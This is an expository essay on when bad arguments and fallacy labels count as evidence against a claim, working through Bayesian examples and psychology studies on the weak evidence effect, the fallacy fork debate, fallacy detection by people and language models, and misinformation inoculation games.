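A parent who tells a three-year-old to go to bed "because I said so" has better reasons but doesn't want to explain them. Adults also argue for purposes other than persuasion. Gerdes thinks that people on social media argue mostly to show which side they are on, and that they leave out some of the best arguments for their own positions. If he is right, a bad argument on social media is weak evidence that no good one exists.

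A prosecutor may have to rely on an unconvincing witness because the judge has excluded the murder weapon. A juror who knew about the ruling would give much less weight to the gap in the prosecution's case than one who assumed the prosecutor had presented all the evidence.

The listener also has to recognise a good argument. Suppose he mistakes half of all good arguments for bad ones, perhaps because he dislikes the conclusion. The able advocate's arguments will then seem bad to him 60% of the time if her claim is true and 85% of the time if it is false. An argument that seems bad should therefore lower his probability for the claim only from 0.50 to 0.41, but he will lower it to 0.22 if he doesn't know that he makes this mistake.

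### Picking the worst advocate

People often hear a bad argument from someone who opposes its conclusion. For example, a columnist might search the other side's posts and print the silliest. Another of Caplan's readers worries that people choose to argue with their most foolish opponents to feel sure they are right.

If the columnist read posts by several able advocates and printed one bad argument, the relevant probability is that at least one of them argued badly. If the figures for the able advocate apply to each of them and they wrote independently, a reader with a prior of 0.50 should revise it as follows.

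| Advocates the columnist read | Chance of at least one bad argument if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Reader's credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.40 |
| 50 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.50 |

With fifty arguments to choose from, the columnist could have found a bad one for any claim. Showing that even the best of the fifty was bad would count much more against the conclusion. It would still count less than fifty independent failures, because advocates of the same view tend to copy one another.

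The number of bad arguments made for a claim mostly reflects how many people hold it, even when nobody goes looking for bad arguments. Most people who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun learned it at school and have never had to defend it, and many would defend it badly. Suppose a popular view has 10,000 advocates, 5% of whom argue well, and a rival view has 20 advocates, half of whom argue well. If each advocate makes one argument, the popular view has 9,500 bad arguments and 500 good ones, while the rival has 10 of each.

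The low success rate of ordinary believers' arguments is also little evidence against their view. If they argue badly 95% of the time when a view of this kind is true and 96% of the time when it is false, hearing one of them argue badly should leave a credence of 0.50 almost unchanged.

### Counting the speaker's belief as well

A person who argues for a claim usually believes it, and her belief may be evidence that the claim is true. The listener may therefore learn both that she believes the claim and that her argument for it is bad. Suppose people like her are twice as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the listener initially gives the claim a probability of 0.50, learning that she believes it should raise that to 0.67, before he hears any reasons. The next table shows what probability he should give the claim after hearing a bad argument, assuming that the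 chances of a good argument are those for people who believe the claim.

| Chance of a good argument (if true, if false) | Ratio for her belief | Ratio for the bad argument | Combined ratio | Credence, from 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80%, 30% | 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 60%, 20% | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10%, 8% | 2 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.66 |

The net effect can be negative, zero or positive. The bad argument lowers his credence from 0.67 in every row, but in the last row he keeps almost all of the increase that came from her belief.

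The people listeners expect to argue best are often the people whose beliefs are most reliable. If the first speaker were an expert whose belief had a ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 1.14 and the listener should end at 0.53, slightly above where he started. The barrister, however, would argue for her client whatever she believed, so her taking the case gives the listener no evidence to offset a bad argument. And someone who has known for years that his brother-in-law believes a claim has already counted that belief, so only the bad argument is new.

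### Faint praise

Psychologists have tested whether people make this kind of inference. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 Cardiff undergraduates a fictional university application from James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics at Newcastle. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and gave a second rating.

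One group read a reference from a teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout his A-levels, the last two years of school. It said only that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". A second group read the same remark from a personal tutor who met James once a term. The third group read the teacher's remark after a paragraph in which he praised James's sharpness and ability to analyse proofs.

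The remark lowered students' ratings when the teacher said nothing else. It had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, who couldn't be expected to know about James's mathematics. When it followed the paragraph of strong praise, it raised ratings that were already high. Some students who lowered their ratings explained that the teacher had left out information about James's ability.

Harris and colleagues explain the fall with the model of silence described earlier. A teacher who wants to help James but won't lie is more likely to leave out his mathematical ability if he is bad at mathematics. The researchers asked students how likely the teacher would be to mention James's ability if he were good at mathematics, and if he were bad at it. Of the 62 students who answered after reading only the weak remark, 58 gave figures that imply a fall, and the other four showed no fall.

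That result is less decisive than it sounds. About half of the 62 had read the tutor's reference, so most of those students also gave figures that imply at least a small fall, yet as a group they showed no reliable fall. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was significant only on a one-tailed test. The model's predictions correlated with individual ratings at 0.43, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. But the model had no free parameters, and individual ratings are harder to predict than averages. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) presents the model as a general framework that specifies when faint praise should lower belief.

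In 2002, Craig McKenzie and his co-workers found that people who heard a weak case for one side of a dispute sometimes became less confident in that side. They proposed a similar explanation, that listeners compare a case with a minimum acceptable strength, which they set above neutral because they expect each side to present its evidence favourably. Harris and colleagues reply that no separate standard is needed, because Bayes's theorem already predicts the loss of confidence.

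### Forgetting the other causes

Other psychologists think the fall is a mistake. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *When good evidence goes bad*, named it the weak evidence effect and reported five experiments on it. For one question, quoted by Brown University (2011), participants estimated how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up at least a fifth of American cars in 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buying one. They gave lower estimates than participants who read nothing about the credit, although a separate group judged that the credit made the outcome more likely.

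Another question was whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years (Fang and Li, 2025, *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty*). People who learned that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops thought a stable government less likely. A third question was whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010 (WWNO, 2013). The weak evidence was that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in a close race.

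In two of the experiments, participants could take a certain $10 or gamble on receiving $30 if a prediction came true. Anyone who cared only about the average payout should have gambled if they thought the prediction was more than one-third likely. One prediction was the Republican victory, and another was that milk in a fridge would spoil by a certain date. Participants who had read about the endorsement, or about a thirty-minute power cut, were less willing to gamble on the outcome that this evidence made more likely.

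Fernbach and colleagues think people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget the others. Suppose other causes have a 40% chance of making electric cars common by 2025, and the tax credit alone would have a 10% chance of doing it. If these causes work independently, the chance of the outcome with the credit is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%. Someone who thinks only about the credit will answer 10%, while someone who hears nothing about it will think about petrol prices and better batteries and answer about 40%. In separate experiments, *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* also found that people ignored relevant causes when they judged probabilities.

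The milk example supports this explanation best, because a power cut isn't an attempt to persuade anyone. Fernbach and colleagues also report that their second experiment ruled out the possibility that participants took weak evidence to mean there was nothing stronger. Readers who discussed the paper online were not convinced, arguing that people who offer evidence usually offer their best. One reader added that a credit of only $250 suggests Congress isn't serious about electric cars. The separate group's ratings count against that last suggestion, though people may notice different things when rating a fact than when using it.

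Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that all five experiments called for quick, intuitive judgements, and people with more time might have remembered the other causes. Sloman said that in politics, one can undermine an opponent's position by emphasising its weakest argument. If this works because the audience forgets the alternatives, it works just as well when everyone knows who picked the argument.

### A contest with sticks

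The two explanations make different predictions. If people forget other causes, weak evidence should lower belief however it reaches them. If they are reasoning about the speaker, weak evidence should lower belief only when they expect her to show her strongest evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins used a game to test the second prediction in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022).

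Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who must decide whether they are longer or shorter than 5 inches on average. Two contestants can see the sticks. One wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter", and the judge knows this. Each contestant shows the judge one stick.

Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a stick of 6 inches. Whether this supports "longer" depends on how she chose the stick. If the sticks come in whole inches and every length is equally likely, the probability that the average is above 5 inches is 0.47 before she shows it (below one half because ties are possible). If she picked the stick at random, the probability rises to 0.54. If she picked the longest, none of the others is longer than 6 inches, and the probability falls to 0.03.

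The researchers showed 723 participants an example set of sticks and asked which one each contestant would reveal. The participants then played the judge, saw one stick, and gave their opinion on a scale where 50 was neutral. The table shows their average belief in the contestant's side after she revealed a stick only an inch from the midpoint.

| What participants expected contestants to show | Participants in the whole study | Average belief after weak evidence |
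| --- | --- | --- |
| The strongest evidence | 485 | 34.7 |
| Something weaker | 238 | 50.1 |

Weak evidence backfired only for people who expected the contestant to show her strongest evidence. Forgetting other causes doesn't easily explain this difference, since both groups saw the same kind of stick. But the people who expected the strongest evidence changed their judgments much less than they should have if they were sure the contestant had shown her best stick, and the other group didn't change theirs at all.

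Barnett and colleagues also compared statistical models of the judgements. In the best-performing model, people who expected the strongest evidence reasoned about the contestant, and the rest took the stick at face value. Its lead over McKenzie's minimum standard was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The researchers measured people's expectations instead of changing them, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought. Asking about the contestants first could also have prompted some participants to think about strategy.

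None of this refutes Fernbach and colleagues. A judge in the stick game has few other causes to overlook, and nobody chose the power cut as evidence to win an argument. People may well make both inferences, one reasonable and the other not, and a fall in belief after weak evidence doesn't by itself show which they made.

### Weak arguments beside strong ones

Speakers rarely offer a weak argument on its own. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) report four experiments in Germany on what happens when weak arguments are mixed with strong ones. In the last experiment, 123 young adults read a hospital group's advertisement for a yearly health check and rated the idea from 1 to 5. Those who read only the strong argument, that the check can detect heart disease early, gave an average rating of 3.56. Adding three moderate arguments, such as tips on diet, raised the average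 to 4.07. Adding three very weak ones instead, such as a free video and a chance to see everyday life in a hospital, lowered it to 3.11.

Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, found something similar with real public health material. Thirty-four smokers read either an official list of ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. Their inclination to quit averaged 3.90 out of 7 after the full list and 5.36 after the short one.

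Weaver and colleagues think that people average the strength of the arguments rather than add it up. Obermaier and Koch think that people average when the extra arguments are clearly weak, but add when they are at least moderately strong. Averaging would be a mistake, because a free video doesn't make heart disease any harder to detect. A more charitable explanation may be that someone who reads one strong argument can imagine others, while someone who reads it alongside a free video may suspect that the hospital has no other strong ones. Neither study tested this. The effect also may not be robust. A recent preprint, *When Less is More*, reports a drop in persuasion in its first study that did not replicate in its second. The students who read about James showed the opposite effect, and thought better of him when his teacher added punctuality to strong praise.

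### From weak evidence to fallacies

These experiments are about weak evidence, and few of the arguments in them are fallacies. James was punctual, which is a small point in his favour, and a 6-inch stick does add to the average. Applying the results to fallacious reasoning requires assuming that listeners notice the fallacy and that the speaker would have used a sound argument if she had one.

The second assumption is doubtful, because fallacies can persuade. A politician with an excellent case for a new hospital may tell a crowd that only a monster would oppose it, if she expects that to get more applause than the waiting-list figures. Her choice reflects her opinion of the crowd more than the strength of her case. A fallacy in a report to a committee of doctors would be stronger evidence that her case was weak, since she would expect them to notice it.

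The closest experiments used arguments that psychologists call specious, meaning false or misleading. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a new compulsory exam. One specious argument was that requiring the exam of graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. Students found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine specious ones if they expected to sit the exam soon. Those who thought it was ten years away found the nine specious arguments more persuasive, apparently because there were more of them.

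In a few studies, adding three specious arguments to three strong ones made the strong ones less persuasive. As Weaver and colleagues point out, a listener who hears a specious argument may decide that the speaker is unreliable and start to doubt her other arguments too. That would move him back towards his prior, as the attack on the investor's adviser did, but would give him no reason to go past it. The result is therefore not evidence that a fallacy pushes belief below where it began.

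A blatant fallacy can weaken the inference that no better argument exists. Suppose a listener with a prior of 0.50 can't tell whether a stranger is the able advocate or the poor one, and thinks each equally likely. If she gives a bad argument and he knows she is able, his credence in her claim should fall to 0.22. But if he doesn't know, the bad argument is also evidence that she is a poor advocate. His credence that she is poor should rise from 0.50 to 0.67, and his credence in her claim should fall only to 0.40. The worse her argument is, the more he should attribute it to her lack of skill rather than to a weakness in the claim.

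## How well a fallacy label works as a sign of falsehood

People often hear an argument called a fallacy without seeing the argument. Suppose a website's moderators delete a comment in favour of zinc but leave up a reply that reads only "Post hoc fallacy!" A stranger who finds the reply can't examine the reasoning, but he can treat the label as evidence about the claim, like a blood test result, if he knows how often critics apply it to arguments for false claims and how often to arguments for true ones.

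Suppose critics label 60% of arguments for false claims as fallacies, and 40% of arguments for true ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of falsehood is 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. If the stranger thought the claim was 50% likely to be false, the label should raise this to 60%, and if he thought it was 10% likely, to 14%. The table gives some other invented rates.

| Arguments for false claims that get the label | Arguments for true claims that get the label | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is false, from 0.50 |
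| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 0.83 |

A label that fits 90% of arguments for false claims is useless as a warning if it fits arguments for true claims just as often. A rare label can be a much better warning. Either label would add almost nothing if the moderators restored the comment and the stranger worked out how strongly it supported the claim.

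### The fallacy fork

Critics can use labels in this way only if they can tell which arguments deserve them. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci argue in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015) that this is much harder than lists of fallacies suggest, because of a dilemma they call the fallacy fork. If a critic defines a fallacy strictly, every argument that fits the definition is bad, but people rarely argue that way. If she defines it loosely enough to cover real arguments, many of them turn out to be reasonable.

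In one of their examples, a man eats a mushroom and feels sick a few hours later. On a strict definition, he commits the post hoc fallacy if he blames the mushroom merely because he ate it before he felt sick. But people rarely infer causes from the order of events alone. Even believers in homeopathy, for example, don't credit their pills with everything that happens after they take them.

On a looser definition, anyone who relies partly on the order of events commits the fallacy. The man fits this definition even though he also knows that some mushrooms are poisonous and that poison causes nausea. His inference would be weaker if he were prone to airsickness and his plane had just taken off. The label fits both situations, so it can't distinguish the stronger inference from the weaker one. A critic could build these conditions into the definition, but then she would have to assess the evidence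 before applying the label, so the label would save her no work.

Boudry and colleagues find the same problem with the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origins. At a séance, several people rest their hands on a glass, which slides from letter to letter and spells out a message. A sceptic explains that people can move a glass without being aware of it. A believer might object that this only explains where the message came from and has no bearing on whether spirits exist.

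But the sceptic's explanation undercuts the message as evidence for spirits, since the people at the table could have produced it themselves. He would commit a fallacy if he claimed to have proved that there are no spirits, but sceptics rarely claim that.

Boudry restated the argument in 2026 in *The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay in the online magazine Persuasion. He used to ask his students to look for fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They saw fallacies everywhere, but most of their examples did not hold up when examined closely, and he found hardly any when he tried the exercise himself. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that people who learn the labels may apply them too freely.

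In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, Boudry accepts that the prosecutor's fallacy is a real and serious mistake. A prosecutor commits it by saying that only one innocent person in 10,000 would match the blood at the scene, and concluding that the defendant has only a one in 10,000 chance of being innocent. But in a city of a million people, about a hundred innocent people would match. Boudry also finds it reassuring when critics attack his character, because he thinks they would have pointed out obvious errors in his essay if there had been any. If he is right about his critics, their personal attacks are weak evidence for his view.

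### What critics can do with a label

In *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017), the neurologist and blogger Steven Novella accepts that the fork exists but thinks most fallacies lie between its two ends, because people qualify bad arguments just enough to make them sound reasonable. One of his examples is a patient who has acupuncture, feels better, and concludes that the acupuncture worked. He also accuses Boudry of the false continuum, the fallacy of denying a distinction because it has no sharp boundary. Some people are definitely tall, for example, even though no sharp line separates tall people from short people.

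Boudry replied in 2018 that he was not complaining about borderline cases. He can name clear examples of pseudoscience, such as astrology, but his critics had told him to read comment sections instead of quoting clear examples of fallacies themselves. He added that readers had accused his article of four different fallacies.

Novella's examples are paraphrases, so they don't settle whether the original speakers overstated their evidence. But he may be right that real fallacies are disguised. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Xie (2026), in *For your own good*, report that people in China were more inclined to accept a threat as reasonable if it could also pass as advice, as people in the Netherlands had been in an earlier study. Such disguises could explain why people who search real debates for fallacies find so few.

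Aikin (2016), in *A Modest Defense of Fallacy Theory*, agrees with Boudry that very few real arguments look like the ones in textbooks. He compares fallacies to negligence. A careless surgeon and a careless accountant do different things, but it is useful to call both negligent because each should have taken more care. He thinks a plausible charge of fallacy obliges the arguer to defend her argument. She may produce more evidence or explain how her premises support her conclusion, or she may have no answer.

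Aikin admits that students who learn only about fallacies argue badly. When an uncle talks about politics at Thanksgiving, they can only accuse him of ad hominem.

Downes (2026), responding to Boudry's essay, says he never stopped teaching fallacies but changed his method. His students learn to notice the signs of a fallacy, then reconstruct the reasoning to check whether one is there, because the signs are often misleading. Finally, they show what is wrong with the reasoning. He thinks a student who names the fallacy in her reply is doing it wrong.

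Aikin and Downes use labels as a doctor uses a screening test, as a reason to look more closely, and the useful evidence comes from that closer look. A critic who works this way can be suspicious of many good arguments, as long as she checks them before she reaches a verdict. Someone who sees only the label "Post hoc fallacy!" doesn't know whether anyone checked the argument.

### How consistently people apply labels

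Counts of fallacies depend heavily on what the researchers count. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, studied 214,646 claims that fact-checkers examined between 2019 and 2024. They had a language model identify the persuasion strategies in each claim, and two researchers merged the results into 48 types. The table shows some of these types.

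| Strategy | Share of claims |
| --- | --- |
| Emotional appeal | 64.7% |
| Appeal to authority | 50.2% |
| Appeal to popularity | 11.2% |
| False cause | 3.8% |
| False dichotomy | 1.9% |
| Straw man (misrepresenting an opponent's view) | 1.1% |
| Appeal to ignorance | 0.4% |

These figures fit the fork fairly well, because the strategies that are nearly always mistakes, such as the straw man, are rare, while the common ones are often reasonable. But many of the claims are short statements with little or no argument, so fallacies were less likely to appear than in a debate.

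Elena Musi and her co-workers found far more. According to *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023), they labelled 621 of 1,135 news items and social media posts about COVID-19, or 55%, as fallacious. Their list of ten fallacies included vagueness and cherry-picking, which are broader than most textbook fallacies. Fact-checkers had chosen the material in both studies, usually because it looked doubtful, so neither figure is a good guide to how often people commit fallacies in ordinary arguments.

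People also disagree about individual cases. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, collected 300 arguments, mostly from the website Reddit, half of them fallacious. Two people independently judged 60 of these and agreed on 53, or 88%. Two people who each labelled half of the arguments at random would agree about 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

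(0.883 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.77

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On another 100 arguments that a language model wrote, two people agreed 84% of the time, for a kappa of 0.68.

One of the disputed arguments was "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist." One judge called it a false dichotomy, since Sally might be an agnostic. The other thought it was true by definition.

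Agreement on everyday arguments could well be lower. Singh found the examples partly by searching for phrases such as "is this a fallacy?" and chose ones with clear answers. The judges also only had to decide whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it committed.

Automatic detectors often label good arguments as fallacies. Singh trained a language model on comments about news stories, and it flagged 64% of the sound arguments in the test. It had apparently learned to associate words such as "therefore" with fallacies. Extra training on pairs of similar good and bad arguments reduced the figure to 27%. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model from 2024, flagged 74% when Singh simply asked whether each argument contained a fallacy, and 19% when given more careful instructions. The test was deliberately hard, since about 60% of the sound arguments looked like common fallacies. Newer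 models may do better.

Mistakes like these make a label less informative. Suppose, as before, that 60% of arguments for false claims and 40% of arguments for true claims really are fallacious. The table shows how informative each labeller's labels would be if it made mistakes as often as it did in Singh's test.

| Who applies the label | Fallacies labelled | Sound arguments labelled | Chance that the claim is false, from 0.50 |
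| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A critic who never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 with careful instructions | 99% | 19% | 0.57 |
| Singh's model after extra training | 95% | 27% | 0.56 |
| Singh's model before extra training | 84% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 with a simple question | 100% | 74% | 0.51 |

This calculation assumes that a labeller's mistakes are unrelated to whether the claim is true, which may not hold for human critics. The students in Plymouth rejected about half of the valid arguments whose conclusions they found unbelievable. A critic like them would label more arguments as fallacious when she already doubted their conclusions. Her labels would then mostly reflect her opinions, so they could be a fair guide to falsehood if those opinions were usually right.

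### Why collections of false claims are not enough

Many researchers have looked for fallacies in misinformation. *Missci* (2024) is a collection of false health claims that misrepresent real scientific publications, with 208 claims according to *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024). The researchers presented each claim as the conclusion of an argument with one accurate premise, taken from the publication, and at least one fallacious premise that fills the gap between the accurate premise and the claim. For example, a study might find that a drug kills a virus in a dish. To conclude that the drug cures patients, someone would have to assume that a dish and a human body are equivalent.

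All the claims in this collection are false, and the researchers reconstructed a fallacy for every one, so the rate of fallacies among the false claims is 100% by design. To judge how well a fallacy label signals falsehood, we also need to know how often people reach true claims by equally bad reasoning, and the collection gives no information about that. For example, some drugs that kill a virus in a dish do cure patients, and people may well announce the cure before anyone has run a trial.

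*A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) has a similar limitation, because it analysed disinformation about topics including COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine but left out trustworthy articles. In each of its four datasets, attempts to cast doubt on someone or something made up more than 20% of the persuasion techniques, but good journalists may cast doubt just as often.

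Someone who infers from these collections that fallacious arguments usually have false conclusions makes the same kind of mistake as the prosecutor. They confuse the probability that an argument is fallacious if its conclusion is false with the probability that its conclusion is false if the argument is fallacious.

A collection that includes both true and false claims can also mislead. Fact-checkers rated 76.3% of the claims in Guo and colleagues' collection false and only 4.3% true, with the rest unclear. If straw men were equally common in all three groups, about three quarters of the claims with a straw man would still be false. The true claims are also unusual, because fact-checkers seldom examine claims that nobody doubts.

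A fallacy that is common in fake news may still be a weak sign of falsehood if it is almost as common in mainstream news. *Lumen* (2021), a study of how texts influence their readers, found appeals to authority in 92% of fake news and 88% of politically centrist mainstream news. The likelihood ratio is only 1.05, so an appeal to authority should raise the probability that a story is fake from 0.50 to 0.51.

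*PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of strategies. It used five language models to detect six kinds of persuasion in news articles and social media posts already classified as disinformation or reliable. On average, the models detected at least one kind in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the reliable texts. Detecting persuasion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.28, which would raise the probability of disinformation from 0.50 to 0.56. Detecting none was more informative, because it happened in 8% of the disinformation and 28% of the reliable texts. That would lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.22.

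Some persuasion strategies were much better signs of disinformation than others. In the next table, a correlation of 0 means that a strategy was equally common in disinformation and reliable texts, and 1 would mean that it appeared in all of the disinformation and none of the reliable texts.

| Strategy | Examples | Correlation with disinformation, across the five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, exaggeration | 0.47 to 0.63 |
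| Attack on reputation | Name-calling, guilt by association | 0.38 to 0.55 |
| Simplification | False dilemma, oversimplified causes | 0.30 to 0.61 |
| Distraction | Straw man, red herring | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Call | Slogans | −0.03 to 0.12 |
| Justification | Appeals to authority and popularity | −0.22 to 0.15 |

This suggests that a charge of oversimplifying might be some evidence that a claim is false, while a charge of appealing to authority is almost no evidence. But the models were not very accurate. When Modzelewski and colleagues compared the models' labels with human ones on a separate set of articles, the models were least accurate at identifying simplification when given the researchers' chosen instructions. A model that recognises a story as false may also be more likely to label it simplistic, in which case the label is not fully independent evidence that the story is false.

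Disinformation also often comes from outlets with a more emotional style than a news agency's, and that style may be what identifies it. If so, a false report written in a news agency's dry style would escape notice, and a true report written in a tabloid style would look suspicious.

None of these studies gives both rates for a named fallacy, such as post hoc or the straw man, as judged by people who didn't know whether the conclusion was true. The stranger would need those rates to replace the invented 60% and 40%.

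### Training people to notice the signs

If misleading techniques are signs of falsehood, people who learn to recognise them should become better at telling true claims from false ones. Psychologists have tested this with online games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which expose players to techniques for spreading misinformation. They call this kind of training "inoculation", by analogy with a vaccine.

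Players who believe fewer false headlines after the game may have become more suspicious of all headlines rather than better at spotting false ones. The table shows the difference for an invented reader who sees equal numbers of true and false headlines.

| | False headlines she calls false | True headlines she calls false | Chance that a headline she calls false really is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
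| Before training | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
| After training, if she is only more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 0.67 |
| After training, if she is better at telling them apart | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |

A researcher who looked only at the false headlines would see the same improvement in both cases, from 60% to 80%. But if the reader has only become more suspicious, she also rejects twice as many true headlines as before, so a headline she calls false is less likely to be false. By a standard measure, her ability to tell true headlines from false ones hasn't changed.

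Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of the two games. Their method separately measured how well people told true items from false ones and how inclined they were to answer "true" or "false" in general. They found that when the true and false items were comparable, playing the games made people more likely to call any item false but no better at telling them apart. Four other teams later repeated an early test of *Bad News* with more true tweets, and found that the game lowered belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones.

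Supporters of inoculation have replied with much more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious overall. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues) found that people were better at telling the two apart when the games also gave them practice with feedback.

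The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, thinks the larger analysis is a good reason to take inoculation more seriously, but he notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group and so may share a flaw. For instance, the false headlines might contain clearer signs of manipulation than real ones do. In that case, the agreement among the 33 results would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. Stafford also points to an independent study in which training increased scepticism without improving discrimination.

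His worry applies to any experiment of this kind. If researchers pick false headlines that illustrate the techniques and true headlines that don't, the techniques will be excellent signs of falsehood in the laboratory, even if they are poor signs elsewhere. Improvement among participants would then show that people can learn to recognise the techniques, but not that the techniques are a good guide to falsehood outside the laboratory.

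Guo and colleagues tried adding a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to different briefings. The fullest briefing taught participants about common strategies, had them practise identifying them, and included the reminder. Everyone then rated how believable 7 true and 13 false claims were on a 1-to-7 scale.

The full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 for familiar ones. Clues in how a claim is presented may be more useful to people who know little about the topic. But a language model wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the result may not apply to falsehoods that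 people write.

Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones when its briefing described the strategies without the reminder. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it did better than with no briefing. People's average rating of true claims, by contrast, stayed between 5.08 and 5.09 under every briefing.
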